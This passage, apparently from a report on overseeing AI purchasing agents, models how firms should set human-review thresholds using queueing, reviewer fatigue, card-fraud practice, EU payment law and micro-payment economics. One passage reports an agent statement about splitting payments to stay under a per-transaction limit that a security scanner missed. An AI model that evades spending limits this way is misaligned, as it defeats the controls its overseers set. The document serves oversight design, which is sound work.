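Under the break-even rule, each review cost a fixed 50 cents and every purchase was judged separately. When a firm has a salaried reviewer, one more review adds nothing to the wage bill, but it makes other requests wait longer, and deals lapse during the wait. Whether a purchase is worth reviewing therefore depends on how many others the firm sends to the same person.

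### One reviewer and 1,200 purchases a day

Suppose a company's agents make 120 purchases an hour for ten hours, each like the $200 trainers, with m = $20 and L = $200. One reviewer handles 40 requests an hour, with q = 75.8% and f = 14.2%, and deals lapse at a rate of 1 an hour. A risk score sorts the purchases into four bands. The volumes and risks are invented.

| Risk of manipulation | Share of purchases | Purchases per hour | Purchases per day | Manipulated per day |
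|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2.4 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 8% | 9.6 | 96 | 4.8 |
| 3% | 20% | 24 | 240 | 7.2 |
| 0.2% | 70% | 84 | 840 | 1.7 |

Because the firm pays the wage either way, c is zero, and reviewing a purchase instead of paying at once gains pLA − (1 − p)mB on average. If the firm reviews the 20% and 5% bands, 12 requests arrive each hour. The waiting-time formula gives w = 1/(1 + 40 − 12) = 1/29, or 3.4%. From this,

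A = 1 − (28/29)(0.242) = 0.766 and B = 1 − (28/29)(0.858) = 0.172.

Reviewing a purchase in the 20% band then gains 0.2 × $200 × 0.766 − 0.8 × $20 × 0.172 = $27.91, or $670 a day for 24 purchases. Reviewing one in the 5% band gains $7.66 − $3.26 = $4.40, or $423 a day for 96 purchases. The next table repeats the calculation for each possible threshold.

| Bands reviewed | Requests per hour | w | A | B | Gain from 20% band | Gain from 5% band | Gain from 3% band | Total per day |
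|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.6% | 0.764 | 0.164 | $671 | – | – | $671 |
| 20% and 5% | 12 | 3.4% | 0.766 | 0.172 | $670 | $423 | – | $1,093 |
| 20%, 5% and 3% | 36 | 20% | 0.806 | 0.314 | $654 | $202 | −$299 | $557 |

Adding the 3% band halves the gain from review, although the band looks profitable beforehand. If w stayed at 3.4%, reviewing the band would gain $1.27 per purchase, or $305 a day. But the band adds 24 requests an hour, which raises w to 20%. At that level, reviewing the band loses $299 a day, and the longer wait reduces the gain from the two riskier bands by another $237. The added requests raise the break-even risk from 2.2% at 12 requests an hour to 3.7% at 36, so the 3% purchases are no longer risky enough to be worth reviewing.

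The 0.2% band isn't worth reviewing at any staffing level. Even with no wait, wrongful refusals would cost about $2.53 more per purchase than the reviewer saved. With one reviewer, sending every request to review would also leave about 800 unanswered by the end of the day.

If fake offers never lapse, reviewing two bands gains $1,076 and reviewing three gains $394, which strengthens the case for leaving the 3% band out of review.

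### The price of a place in the queue

A firm doesn't have to take all of the 3% band or none of it. To find the best number, it can work out what one more review costs the other requests. A deal that is still open when the reviewer reaches it is worth

V = (1 − p)m(1 − f) − pL(1 − q)

on average, which is $4.05 in the 20% band, $13.88 in the 5% band and $15.19 in the 3% band. One more request an hour raises w by h/(h + r − a)². Multiplying that by the total V of the requests arriving each hour gives the cost to the others. It is 17 cents at 12 requests an hour, 95 cents at 23, and $20.30 at 36.

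The firm should keep adding purchases from the 3% band until the gain from reviewing one more falls to this cost. The two are equal, at 95 cents, when the reviewer gets 23 requests an hour, 11 of them from that band. If the firm picks those 11 at random, the total gain is $1,167 a day.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) calls this cost the "shadow price of capacity" and proves that the best cut-off for sending a case to a person never falls, and usually rises, as the backlog grows. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reaches a similar rule for social media posts. A post should go to a moderator only if the loss from leaving it to software exceeds the delay that reviewing it would cause, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting.

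The company can apply the same idea by sending a 3% purchase to review only when the reviewer has fewer than two requests, counting the one in progress, and paying at once otherwise. Requests then arrive at 36 an hour when the reviewer has fewer than two and at 12 an hour when the reviewer has two or more. The reviewer has no requests 33% of the time, one 29% of the time and two or more 38% of the time. A request that arrives with n others ahead of it must wait for n + 1 reviews, including its own, and its deal has a 40/41 chance of surviving each one. Adding up the bands gives $1,253 a day. The reviewer sees about 15 of the 3% purchases each hour, more than under the random rule, but at times when those purchases delay fewer other requests.

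This rule leaves the reviewer idle a third of the time. A manager who filled all of that time would be sending 40 requests an hour to someone who can handle 40, and the backlog would keep growing. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) derives a threshold that does use all the capacity. If an inspector can check a third of all transactions, the threshold sends the riskiest third to the inspector. That is correct in the paper's setting, where the inspector never makes a mistake and checks a transaction when it arrives or not at all, so no queue forms.

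### Whether to hire another reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer doubles the review speed to 80 requests an hour. With three bands under review, w falls from 20% to 1/45, or 2.2%. The 20% band then gains $671, the 5% band $439 and the 3% band $349, for a total of $1,459 a day. Before rounding, that is $367 more than one reviewer achieves with two bands. The second reviewer costs $300 for ten hours at $30 an hour, so the net gain seems to be $67 a day.

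That depends on the firm lowering the threshold when it hires the second reviewer. If it still reviews only the 20% and 5% bands, the second reviewer adds $29 a day, because the wait for review was already short.

Two people are also slower than one person working twice as fast, since each still needs a minute and a half per request. *SARC* uses a standard queueing model for several reviewers, in which w is 3.0%, the total is $1,418, and the extra gain falls to $325.

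The comparison changes more if the firm first improves how it uses one reviewer. Compared with the $1,253 from the queue-based rule, a second reviewer adds only $165, much less than the wage. A firm should therefore try such a rule before hiring. It might still hire a second reviewer to cover sickness or lunch breaks, which this calculation leaves out.

The best threshold also depends on how fast deals lapse and how well the reviewer judges them.

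| Change to the example | Review 20% band | Review 20% and 5% | Review 20%, 5% and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $671 | $1,093 | $557 |
| Deals lapse at 0.1 per hour | $673 | $1,137 | $1,448 |
| Deals lapse at 5 per hour | $662 | $925 | −$1,248 |
| q rises to 90% | $803 | $1,356 | $939 |
| Weaker reviewer (q = 45%, f = 8.3%) | $405 | $647 | $53 |

The lapse rate matters most for the 3% band. Reviewing the whole band is better than leaving it out if deals last more than about 2.6 hours on average, as they might for office supplies. A seller's promise to hold the goods can therefore substitute for a second reviewer. Raising q to 90% makes review more valuable, but reviewing the whole band still isn't worthwhile because too many sound deals lapse during the wait.

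With the weaker reviewer, refusing the 20% band is still better than reviewing it, and gains $576 a day. Refusing that band and reviewing only the 5% band gains about $820 in total.

### Tired reviewers

In the example so far, the reviewer catches the same share of manipulated purchases at 120 requests a day as at 360. That is doubtful, because testers' catch rates fell after 50 prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue changes the best threshold. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and a program gave each a risk score. Actions that scored above the threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, the chance of a correct decision fell by two percentage points with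 every review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way. A firm also shouldn't copy the 64% to 72%, because Turan chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed approval or were forbidden, whereas only about 1.5% of the purchases in the example are manipulated, so the best share of those purchases to review would be much lower.

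Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a different curve, in which people improve briefly before they decline. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% early in the session and then falls towards 70%. For image classification tasks, they trained a program to choose between a person and an AI classifier for each image, taking into account how many images the person had already judged. It was more accurate than programs that ignored fatigue. The human judgements were also simulated, using curves based on psychology research.

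Reviewers may also check less when they are busy, even if they are not tired. In the model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer with a long queue lets more items through unchecked and spends less time on the risky ones. A firm that measures its catch rate on a quiet morning may therefore overestimate the rate for a busy afternoon, even with a fresh reviewer.

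A modest effect of either kind would change the result in the example. If tripling the daily reviews from 120 to 360 cut q from 75.8% to 50%, reviewing three bands would lose $137 a day instead of gaining $557. This is another reason to add a second reviewer, who would halve each person's load to 180. A firm with only one reviewer could raise the threshold late in the shift if test cases show that the catch rate falls then.

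### What to record

Four records show whether the threshold still fits the people behind it.

| Record | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request | It keeps rising during the day | Raise the threshold until the queue clears |
| Time spent on each decision | It falls while the approval rate stays the same | Run more test cases and rotate reviewers |
| Share of purchases refused | It changes suddenly | Recheck a sample to see whether p, q or f has moved |
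| Test cases caught | Well below the usual number | Recalculate the threshold with the lower q |

The second warning sign comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which also suggests watching whether people take longer over more complicated cases, as they should. It recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, so an employee who wants a laptop should not approve its purchase.

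The firm needs to decide in advance how few catches on test cases should raise an alarm. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 75.8% will catch 24 or fewer of 40 test cases only about 2% of the time, but a reviewer whose rate has dropped to 50% will do so about 92% of the time. An alarm level of 24 is therefore reasonable. If test cases make up 2% of 120 requests a day, running 40 of them takes more than three working weeks.

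A low score can mean that reviewers are overloaded or that the cases are too hard. To find out which, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge past cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under normal load. If people do much better with more time, the firm should send reviewers fewer requests. If they don't, it should improve the approval screen or the reviewers' training.

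### When to move the threshold

The queue-based rule adjusts the threshold from minute to minute. The estimates it uses should be updated less often, perhaps monthly, because a few days of data contain too few manipulated purchases to learn from.

A sudden rise in risk should prompt a change before the monthly update. If a new trick doubles the risk in the 3% band to 6%, the best number of those purchases to review rises from 11 an hour to 20, even though everyone then waits longer. Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off should fall when the automated system becomes less reliable, provided the extra risk outweighs the extra harm from crowding.

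Sometimes no adjustment within company policy will help. Suppose the policy requires review of every purchase with a risk of 3% or more, which normally means 36 requests an hour. On one day in five, new tricks push the number to 60. The average is 40.8 an hour, slightly more than the reviewer can handle, so the backlog grows from week to week. The firm then has to hire another reviewer, limit its agents' purchases or change the policy.

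The company learns nothing about the risk of purchases that never go to review. Lykouris and Weng address this problem by reviewing some posts purely to learn from them, with at most one such post in the queue at a time. The company could do the same with its 0.2% band. Each of these reviews would cost an average of about $3 in lost deals, which is little to pay for finding out that the true risk is 4%.

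### How an agent earns a higher limit

An agent whose purchases turn out well may deserve a higher spending limit, but the firm has to judge it on what it proposed before review, because the reviewer's corrections improve the final results. Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposed purchases are manipulated and the reviewer catches 75.8% of them. Only about 1.2% of the proposals then end in a manipulated purchase, so the agent looks about four times as safe as it is. Azevedo (2026) calls this "masking" in *Minimal Oversight* and argues that an agent's authority should depend on its results before correction.

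The reviewer's refusals therefore have to count against the agent once a second person confirms they were right. If the reviewer found no manipulated purchases in about 180 reviews, the firm could be 95% confident that the risk of manipulation was below the 2.2% break-even level, even allowing for those the reviewer missed. It could then let similar purchases through without review. The 180 should include purchases near the new limit, because a clean record on $20 cables is weak evidence about $2,000 laptops.

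Azevedo also gives a formula for the smallest share of an agent's work that people must check to meet a quality target. If the firm wants no more than 2% of purchases to be manipulated, and the agent's rate without review is 5%, the share is (5% − 2%)/(5% × 75.8%), or 79%. This assumes that the firm picks purchases for review at random. A risk score that finds the manipulated ones reduces the share considerably. The formula also ignores sound deals lost in review, so it can show that a given team can't meet a target but not that the target is worth meeting.

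An agent should lose its higher limit when it changes. Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a bank's claim that an agent is reliable expires after a set period. A new model, wider permissions or the removal of an important control can end it sooner. The paper also assesses human approval by the logs rather than the settings, so if reviewers approve everything by reflex, the bank has to treat the agent as less supervised than its settings suggest.

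### When the queue overflows

On a busy day, more requests may arrive than the reviewer can answer in time. The firm can refuse the extra purchases, hold them until someone is free, or pay for them without review, and the best choice depends on the risk.

| Risk | Average result of paying without review | Average result of refusing | Best choice when the queue is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$24.00 | $0 | Hold, and refuse if nobody answers |
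| 5% | $9.00 | $0 | Hold if the wait will be under 26 minutes, otherwise pay |
| 3% | $13.40 | $0 | Hold if the wait will be under 7.5 minutes, otherwise pay |

The time limits come from comparing the value of paying at once with V, the value of a deal that survives until the review. For a 5% purchase, waiting is better if the deal has at least a 65% chance of surviving ($9.00 divided by $13.88), which means a wait of up to 26 minutes when deals lapse at a rate of one an hour. The software should estimate the wait when the request arrives and pay immediately if it will be too long, because holding the purchase for 26 minutes and then paying anyway would risk losing the deal without getting a review. The limits ignore the delay to other requests, so the firm should shorten them when the queue is busy.

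*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a flood of requests by either narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope, for instance to known sellers until the queue clears, reduces the reviewers' load. Requiring a second approver doubles it, so a team with no time to spare would have to make 72 decisions an hour for 36 requests.

Another way to prevent overflow is to limit how many review requests each agent can make, so that one badly configured agent can't fill the queue for everyone. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes such an allowance for people who submit AI-generated work to institutions, with a separate route for those who exceed it. It warns that this route also has limited capacity, so a second queue will form if too many requests take it. A company that sends its overflow to a senior manager should first check how many requests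 an hour that manager can answer.

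## What fraud review in payments shows

Online shops and banks sorted purchases into approve, review and decline long before AI agents began to shop. The shop's software scores each order by how likely it is to be fraudulent, which usually means that someone is using a stolen card. The software accepts orders with low scores, declines those with very high ones, and sends the rest to an analyst, who might phone the customer or compare the delivery address with those on earlier orders. The bank that issued the card scores the payment separately. It has only seconds to answer, so in unclear cases it may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment instead of sending it to an analyst.

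Delaying a purchase for review harms a shop less than a buyer. A shop owns the trainers it sells and can set a pair aside while an analyst checks the order, but an agent's user may lose them to another customer during the wait. A firm that applied a shop's review threshold to its own agents would therefore probably send too many purchases to review.

### Why the cut-off depends on the price

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to investigate. Its cut-off comes from the shop's profit in four cases. For an order with price x, the shop earns a share g of the price if it passes an honest order and loses a share d if it passes a fraudulent one. An investigation costs c, and investigating an honest customer costs a further k in goodwill, such as a coupon or lost future business.

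| Decision | Order is honest | Order is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | gx | −dx |
| Investigate | −c − k | −c |

If the probability of fraud is p, passing the order earns (1 − p)gx − pdx on average, and investigating it earns −c − (1 − p)k. Passing is better when

p < (c + k + gx) / ((g + d)x + k).

The next table assumes a 10% profit margin, a 90% loss, a $2 investigation cost and $5 in lost goodwill. The last column gives the cut-off under a simpler rule, which calls for investigation when the price times the probability of fraud exceeds about $26. That amount was chosen so that both rules give the same cut-off for a $200 purchase.

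| Price | Highest risk the shop should pass | Highest risk under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 36% | No limit |
| $50 | 22% | 53% |
| $200 | 13% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| $2,000 | 10.3% | 1.3% |

The tolerable risk falls as the price rises because the $7 for investigation and lost goodwill matters less on a larger order. It never falls below g/(g + d), or 10% here, because the profit on an honest order and the loss on a fraudulent one both grow in proportion to the price.

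The simpler rule leaves out that profit. Butler and colleagues object that it would send nearly every expensive order for investigation and delay honest customers. A $2,000 order with a 5% risk scores $100, so the rule flags it for investigation, although passing it earns $100 on average and investigating it loses about $7. The rule also fails on cheap orders. It passes a $20 order with a 60% risk, which loses $10 on average, while investigating it would lose $4.

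However, this result depends heavily on the profit table's assumption that an honest order earns nothing once the shop investigates it. If analysts cleared every honest order and the customers still bought, the cut-off would be (c + k)/(dx + k), which is 3.8% at $200 and 0.4% at $2,000. Multiplying price by risk would then be nearly right for large orders, with a limit of just under $8. That rule therefore fails to the extent that review loses good sales. The trainers example lies between the two extremes, since the weaker reviewer loses about 13% of sound deals, and its floor of 2.6% is between 0% and 10%.

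Criminals learn where the cut-off is and place orders just below it. When Amazon's system learns from confirmed cases, it gives the most weight to those closest to the cut-off, and the weight shrinks exponentially with distance. The system also prepares a range of settings, from few investigations that each catch a lot of fraud to many that each catch less, so managers can switch when the number of investigators changes. A firm with purchasing agents could similarly work out thresholds in advance for one, two and three available reviewers.

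### Where merchants set their cut-offs

The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) presents a late-2025 survey of 1,278 merchants in 37 countries. The council is an association of companies that deal with payments and fraud. These figures come from the roughly half of respondents who work on fraud.

| Measure | All merchants | Council members |
|---|---|---|
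| Orders that a person reviews | 21% | 8% |
| Reviewed orders that the merchant then declines | 18% | 22% |
| Orders rejected on suspicion of fraud | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Accepted orders that prove fraudulent | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Of every 100 orders at an average merchant, 21 go to a human reviewer, who accepts about 17 and declines about four. The merchant rejects about five in total, so software alone declines one or two. That suggests merchants set the cut-off for automatic refusal very high and want a person to review most orders before rejecting them. The calculation is rough because it combines separate averages in which a small shop counts as much as a large one.

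The 82% acceptance rate doesn't mean that merchants review too many orders. If analysts made no mistakes, the average risk among reviewed orders would be 18%, but the cut-off for review is the risk of the safest order they see. In the earlier example with four risk bands, one reviewer handled purchases with risks of 20% and 5%, which averaged 8%. Merchants' cut-offs could likewise be well below their average, at only a few percent.

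Much fraud gets past both software and human reviewers. An average merchant accepts about 95 of every 100 orders, and 3.3 of those are fraudulent. Even if all 5.2 rejected orders were fraudulent, the merchant would have caught only 61% of the fraud.

Some rejected orders are certainly honest. In reporting their rate of false declines, 16% of merchants said 2% or less, 38% said between 2% and 5%, 27% said between 5% and 10%, and 13% said above 10%. Merchants may not all have calculated this rate in the same way, since 40% gave a figure above 5%, and the average share of orders that merchants reject for any reason is only about 5%.

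Suppose a merchant wrongly rejects 3% of its orders and correctly rejects another 2.2%. More than half of the customers it turns away are honest, but the refusals still save money. With $200 orders and the margins above, the merchant gives up $60 of profit per 100 orders and avoids $396 in losses. A high number of false declines is therefore weak evidence that a cut-off is too strict. Card networks penalise merchants with high fraud rates, which is another reason to refuse doubtful orders.

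The council's members review and reject fewer orders than other large merchants, yet lose less to fraud. A merchant can't achieve all three by moving its review threshold, because passing more orders normally lets more fraud through. Members must therefore have better risk scores, safer customers or both. They screen 83% of orders with software, compared with 52% at the other merchants. Only about 60 members answered, mostly large companies and about half of them North American, so part of the gap may come from what they sell. Still, the comparison suggests that a firm should try to improve its risk score before spending much time adjusting the threshold.

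Costs also seem to be affecting where merchants set their cut-offs. The share of orders that people review fell from 25% in the 2024 survey to 21% in the latest one, while the share of merchants whose top priority is cutting the cost of fraud management rose from 10% to 29%. Fraud among accepted orders rose from 3.0% to 3.5% in the past year. Merchants may be accepting more fraud to spend less on analysts, but the latest survey also included more European companies and fewer North American ones, which could explain some of the change.

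### A threshold written into European law

European law usually requires a cardholder to confirm an online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. Article 18 of the EU's technical standards, *Transaction risk analysis*, allows a payment provider to skip this step for low-risk payments up to a limit that depends on the provider's fraud rate.

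| Largest card payment that may skip the step | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud allowed per €100 million of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €130,000 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €60,000 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €10,000 |

The provider must also score each payment and check in real time for six warning signs, including malware, an abnormal location and unusual spending. So a €40 payment from an infected phone doesn't qualify, however good the provider's record is.

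According to the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, the fraud rate covers all of a provider's remote card payments, whatever their size. A provider with a rate of 0.10% can skip strong customer authentication only for payments up to €100, even if its payments between €100 and €250 are almost free of fraud.

The rule gives providers a commercial reason to detect fraud accurately. For a €200 pair of trainers, a provider with a fraud rate of 0.06% can skip authentication for low-risk buyers, but one with a rate of 0.07% can't use this exemption for any buyer. In the card data discussed earlier, roughly 11% of authentication challenges ended in a timeout. At that rate, skipping 1,000 challenges would avoid about 110 timeouts, though some of those would involve thieves. Providers can't gain much by skipping authentication carelessly, because fraud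 on exempt payments counts towards the same rate, and a provider that exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption.

If a payment at the top of each tier carried the highest fraud rate allowed, the expected fraud would be 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The first two tiers are close to the rule that Butler and colleagues reject, which keeps price multiplied by risk below a fixed amount. The law need not agree with Butler and colleagues' calculation, because the law is meant to protect payers and the calculation maximises a shop's profit.

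European merchants in the Merchant Risk Council's survey said 3.8% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent, 29 times the law's loosest limit. One likely reason for the gap is that merchants also count customers who lie to get a refund. The legal rate also measures fraud as a share of value, while the survey measures it as a share of orders. A firm that uses a fraud rate from elsewhere as its first guess at p should check what the rate includes.

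A company could write a similar schedule for its agents, with higher limits for those with better records, but it would need a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that less than 0.13% of purchases are manipulated takes about 2,300 purchases in a row in which careful checks find no manipulation. Showing that the rate is below 0.06% takes 5,000, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. A payment provider processes that many quickly, but an office whose agent makes 50 purchases a week would need almost eleven months to reach 2,300 and more than eleven years to reach 30,000. Schedules like this make more sense for a wallet provider that can pool the records of many users.

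The EU is replacing the law behind these standards. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The regulation was not yet law in early November because the European Parliament still had to vote. According to Borsa Italiana's *Ue*, its measures will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication. An earlier summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, gave 21 months for most of the regulation and 27 for the articles on verifying who receives a payment. The current limits will therefore probably stay in use well into 2028, and new technical standards could then change them.

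### Payments too small to review

Some agents buy data and other online services from software, often for less than a cent at a time. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026), who work for the company Gordon AI, tested a set of fraud detectors on such payments. They generated artificial traffic from the statistics of 1,068 real payments. The median payment was $0.007, and 99% were for $0.25 or less.

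Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times the median payment. On the test traffic, they estimate that running the detectors would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect payments worth $18. (A table in the paper gives the total as $130.) Larger payments would solve this problem, but cheaper reviewers wouldn't, because even at ten cents per review the total would be about $24.

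| Median payment | Cost of detection and missed fraud, as a multiple of all payments |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul place the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05, and interpolating between their figures gives about $0.06. At that point the control costs as much as everything the agents spend, which is a very generous definition of breaking even. Review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. For a purchase with a 5% risk and a gain of 10% of the price, a $1 review becomes worthwhile at about $86 with the weaker reviewer and $48 with the better one. They are right that firms can afford to review individual payments once agents spend dollars instead of cents, but a $5 payment would usually still be too small to justify review.

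For tiny payments, they conclude that a person should examine the agent once enough evidence has built up, rather than individual payments. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day to a data supplier at a listed price of 0.7 cents, and the supplier adds 30%. Each overcharge is about a fifth of a cent, too little to justify a person's time, but together they cost $2.10 a day. If a review of the agent's record costs $1 and has a 45% chance of spotting the problem, it pays for itself on average by preventing just over a day of overcharging. If there is only a 5% chance that the supplier is overcharging, the review still pays for itself if the overcharging would otherwise last more than about three weeks.

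An agent's record also contains evidence missing from any single payment. In the test, the detectors flagged only 3% of sessions in which a genuine seller overcharged, while mistakenly flagging 6.5% of honest sessions. The overcharges ranged from 15% to 70%, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quoted price. Catching more overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Over many payments, honest variation tends to average out. If honest prices vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 25%, a single 30% overcharge is barely unusual. The average of 100 independent payments has a standard deviation of only 2.5%, so a steady 30% overcharge would be obvious.

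A seller can still raise its prices slowly until the higher prices look normal. Srivastava and Paul therefore recommend comparing prices with an outside reference, such as the seller's publicly advertised price, because the seller can only change that price for every buyer at once.

These results rest on narrow evidence because the real payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them, and the payment system doesn't allow reversals. A firm whose agents make tiny payments should calculate its own median before deciding that people don't need to review each one.

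### When software may decide alone

A company that stops reviewing some payments saves its reviewers' time but loses whatever they would have caught. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, compares the two with a formula for the gain from automating some decisions instead of having people review everything:

gain = c(N − H) − qF + (1 − q)K − γG.

Here N is the number of payments and H the number that people still review, so c(N − H) is the saving on reviews. F is the value of the fraud that the software approves, and a reviewer would have caught a share q of it. K is the value of the fraud that the software blocks, including a share 1 − q that a reviewer would have missed. G is the value of the sound payments that it blocks by mistake, and γ is the cost of each dollar blocked. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even cost of a review:

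c = (qF − (1 − q)K + γG) / (N − H).

Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases at $200 each. Software pays for 800 and blocks none, while people review the other 200 and check a random 80 of the 800. If 1% of the 800 are manipulated, F is $1,600. With the weaker reviewer, the break-even cost of a review is 0.45 × $1,600 / 720, or $1.00, so automation saves money only if a review costs more than that.

The formula leaves out the good purchases lost because of review. For the trainers at a 1% risk, those losses cost more than the weaker reviewer saves, so software should pay without review even if review is free. The formula suits banks and shops better than buyers, because banks and shops lose few sales while they check.

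A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows F, because people don't review the payments that software approves. Deng proves that F can't be determined from risk scores and past results alone. Two companies could have the same records and the same scores for today's payments, yet every payment the software approves today could be sound at one company and fraudulent at the other. Nobody could tell the companies apart from their records until today's results arrived.

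A company therefore needs recent random checks of the payments that software approves, as well as an assumption about how fast the risk can change. In Deng's framework, software may approve a group of payments by itself only if

upper bound on past risk + (largest possible daily rise × average age of the checks) ≤ risk limit.

One example uses a public dataset of online card payments, with a fraud limit of 2%. On the first day of the test, 6,643 completed random checks of payments with low scores had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound, which allows for chance, was 1.906%. This was below the limit, so with no allowance for change, the software could approve the group. It approved 2,777 payments that day and left 490 to people, who also checked a random 308 of the approved ones. In total, people checked 24.4% of the day's payments. Of the approved payments, 1.48% later proved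 fraudulent.

The group passed by a small margin. The checks were 15 days old on average, so the group would have failed if the company had allowed for a daily rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points. The next table gives average results for three datasets, again with no allowance for change.

| Payments | Fraud limit for approvals | Software decides | People check | Fraud among approved payments |
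|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The two middle columns add up to more than 100% because people also check some of the payments that software decides. For the online card payments, allowing for a daily rise of 0.05 percentage points cut the software's share from 84.4% to 5.4%, and doubling the allowance cut it to zero. The software's share depends heavily on the allowance, but Deng found that past data were too sparse to set it.

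Increasing random checks can either reduce or add to reviewers' total workload. When reviewers checked a random 5% of the online card payments, their total workload was 27.0% of payments. At 10%, it fell to 23.2% because the extra evidence let the software approve more payments. At 30%, it rose to 37.6% because the random checks themselves took so much time.

Deng simulated the random checks and the delays before results arrived, so no real fraud team has tested the framework. A simpler rule, which set the cut-offs once from earlier checks, did better on two of the three datasets. It let software decide 88.6% of the European card payments and 86.6% of the bitcoin transactions with less human checking, and it stayed within the same fraud limits on average. Continued checking is still useful because a fixed cut-off gives no warning when the risk changes.

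The quality of the score matters at least as much as the rule. When Deng replaced the scoring program with a simpler one, the software's share of the online card payments fell from 84.4% to 35.6%. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that audit patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This was probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A firm choosing a shopping agent should compare how much review each candidate needs as well as how often it is right.

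### Where the comparison with card fraud fails

Card fraud checks mostly look for someone pretending to be the cardholder. Several of the warning signs in Article 18 concern the payer's device, location and spending habits. A manipulated agent pays from its usual device with valid credentials, so these signs don't appear. If a reseller has lied about the concert seats, asking the user to confirm the payment verifies who is buying but doesn't reveal the lie.

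Security tools for AI agents can miss the problem too. Srivastava and Paul tested a widely used scanner on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit", and the scanner did not flag it. It did flag a standard attempt to make a model ignore its rules. A bank's existing risk score, by contrast, may flag a sound purchase because it came from a data centre at 3 a.m. A risk score for agents' purchases needs different information, such as the seller's history, prices elsewhere and what the user asked for.

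Agents' mistakes also take longer to discover. Cardholders can recognise a stranger's payment as soon as they see it on a statement, but the user of a shopping agent expects the charge and may discover the problem only when the goods arrive or break. FraudFox learns from confirmed fraud, so it can't adapt to a new trick until someone reports it. In Deng's bitcoin study, with random checks of 20% of transactions, software decided 75.3% of transactions when results arrived at once but only 42.4% when they took seven periods.

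Many steered purchases will never lead to a dispute, because a user who pays $26 too much for the right shoes may never find out. The firm will then record the purchase as sound, and a program trained on its records will rate the seller as safe. In an earlier example, a 0.93% risk of paying a fake shop and a 15% risk of a $26 overpayment were together just enough to justify review. If users dispute only one overpayment in ten, the firm will estimate the overpayment risk at 1.5%. It will then expect review to prevent about $1.07 in losses per purchase at a cost of about $3.01, so it won't review these purchases.

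Disputes can also overstate the problem. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 64% of merchants reported a rise in first-party misuse, in which customers abuse the refund or dispute process after receiving their goods. Such customers can now falsely claim that an agent bought something without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the dominant form of abuse wherever buyers can reverse payments.

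A firm therefore shouldn't estimate p from disputes alone. If 15% of purchases are steered and users dispute a tenth of those, 200 purchases will produce about three disputes. A person who compared all 200 with the other offers available at the time could find up to 30.

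## How much an agent may spend without asking

An office might let an AI agent order its printer supplies each month. The agent has information on how much paper is left and what each department plans to print, which the manager would need an hour to gather. A fixed monthly order would waste that information, but an agent with no limit may order too much. Economists call this trade-off the delegation problem, and Bengt Holmström began its formal study in the 1970s.

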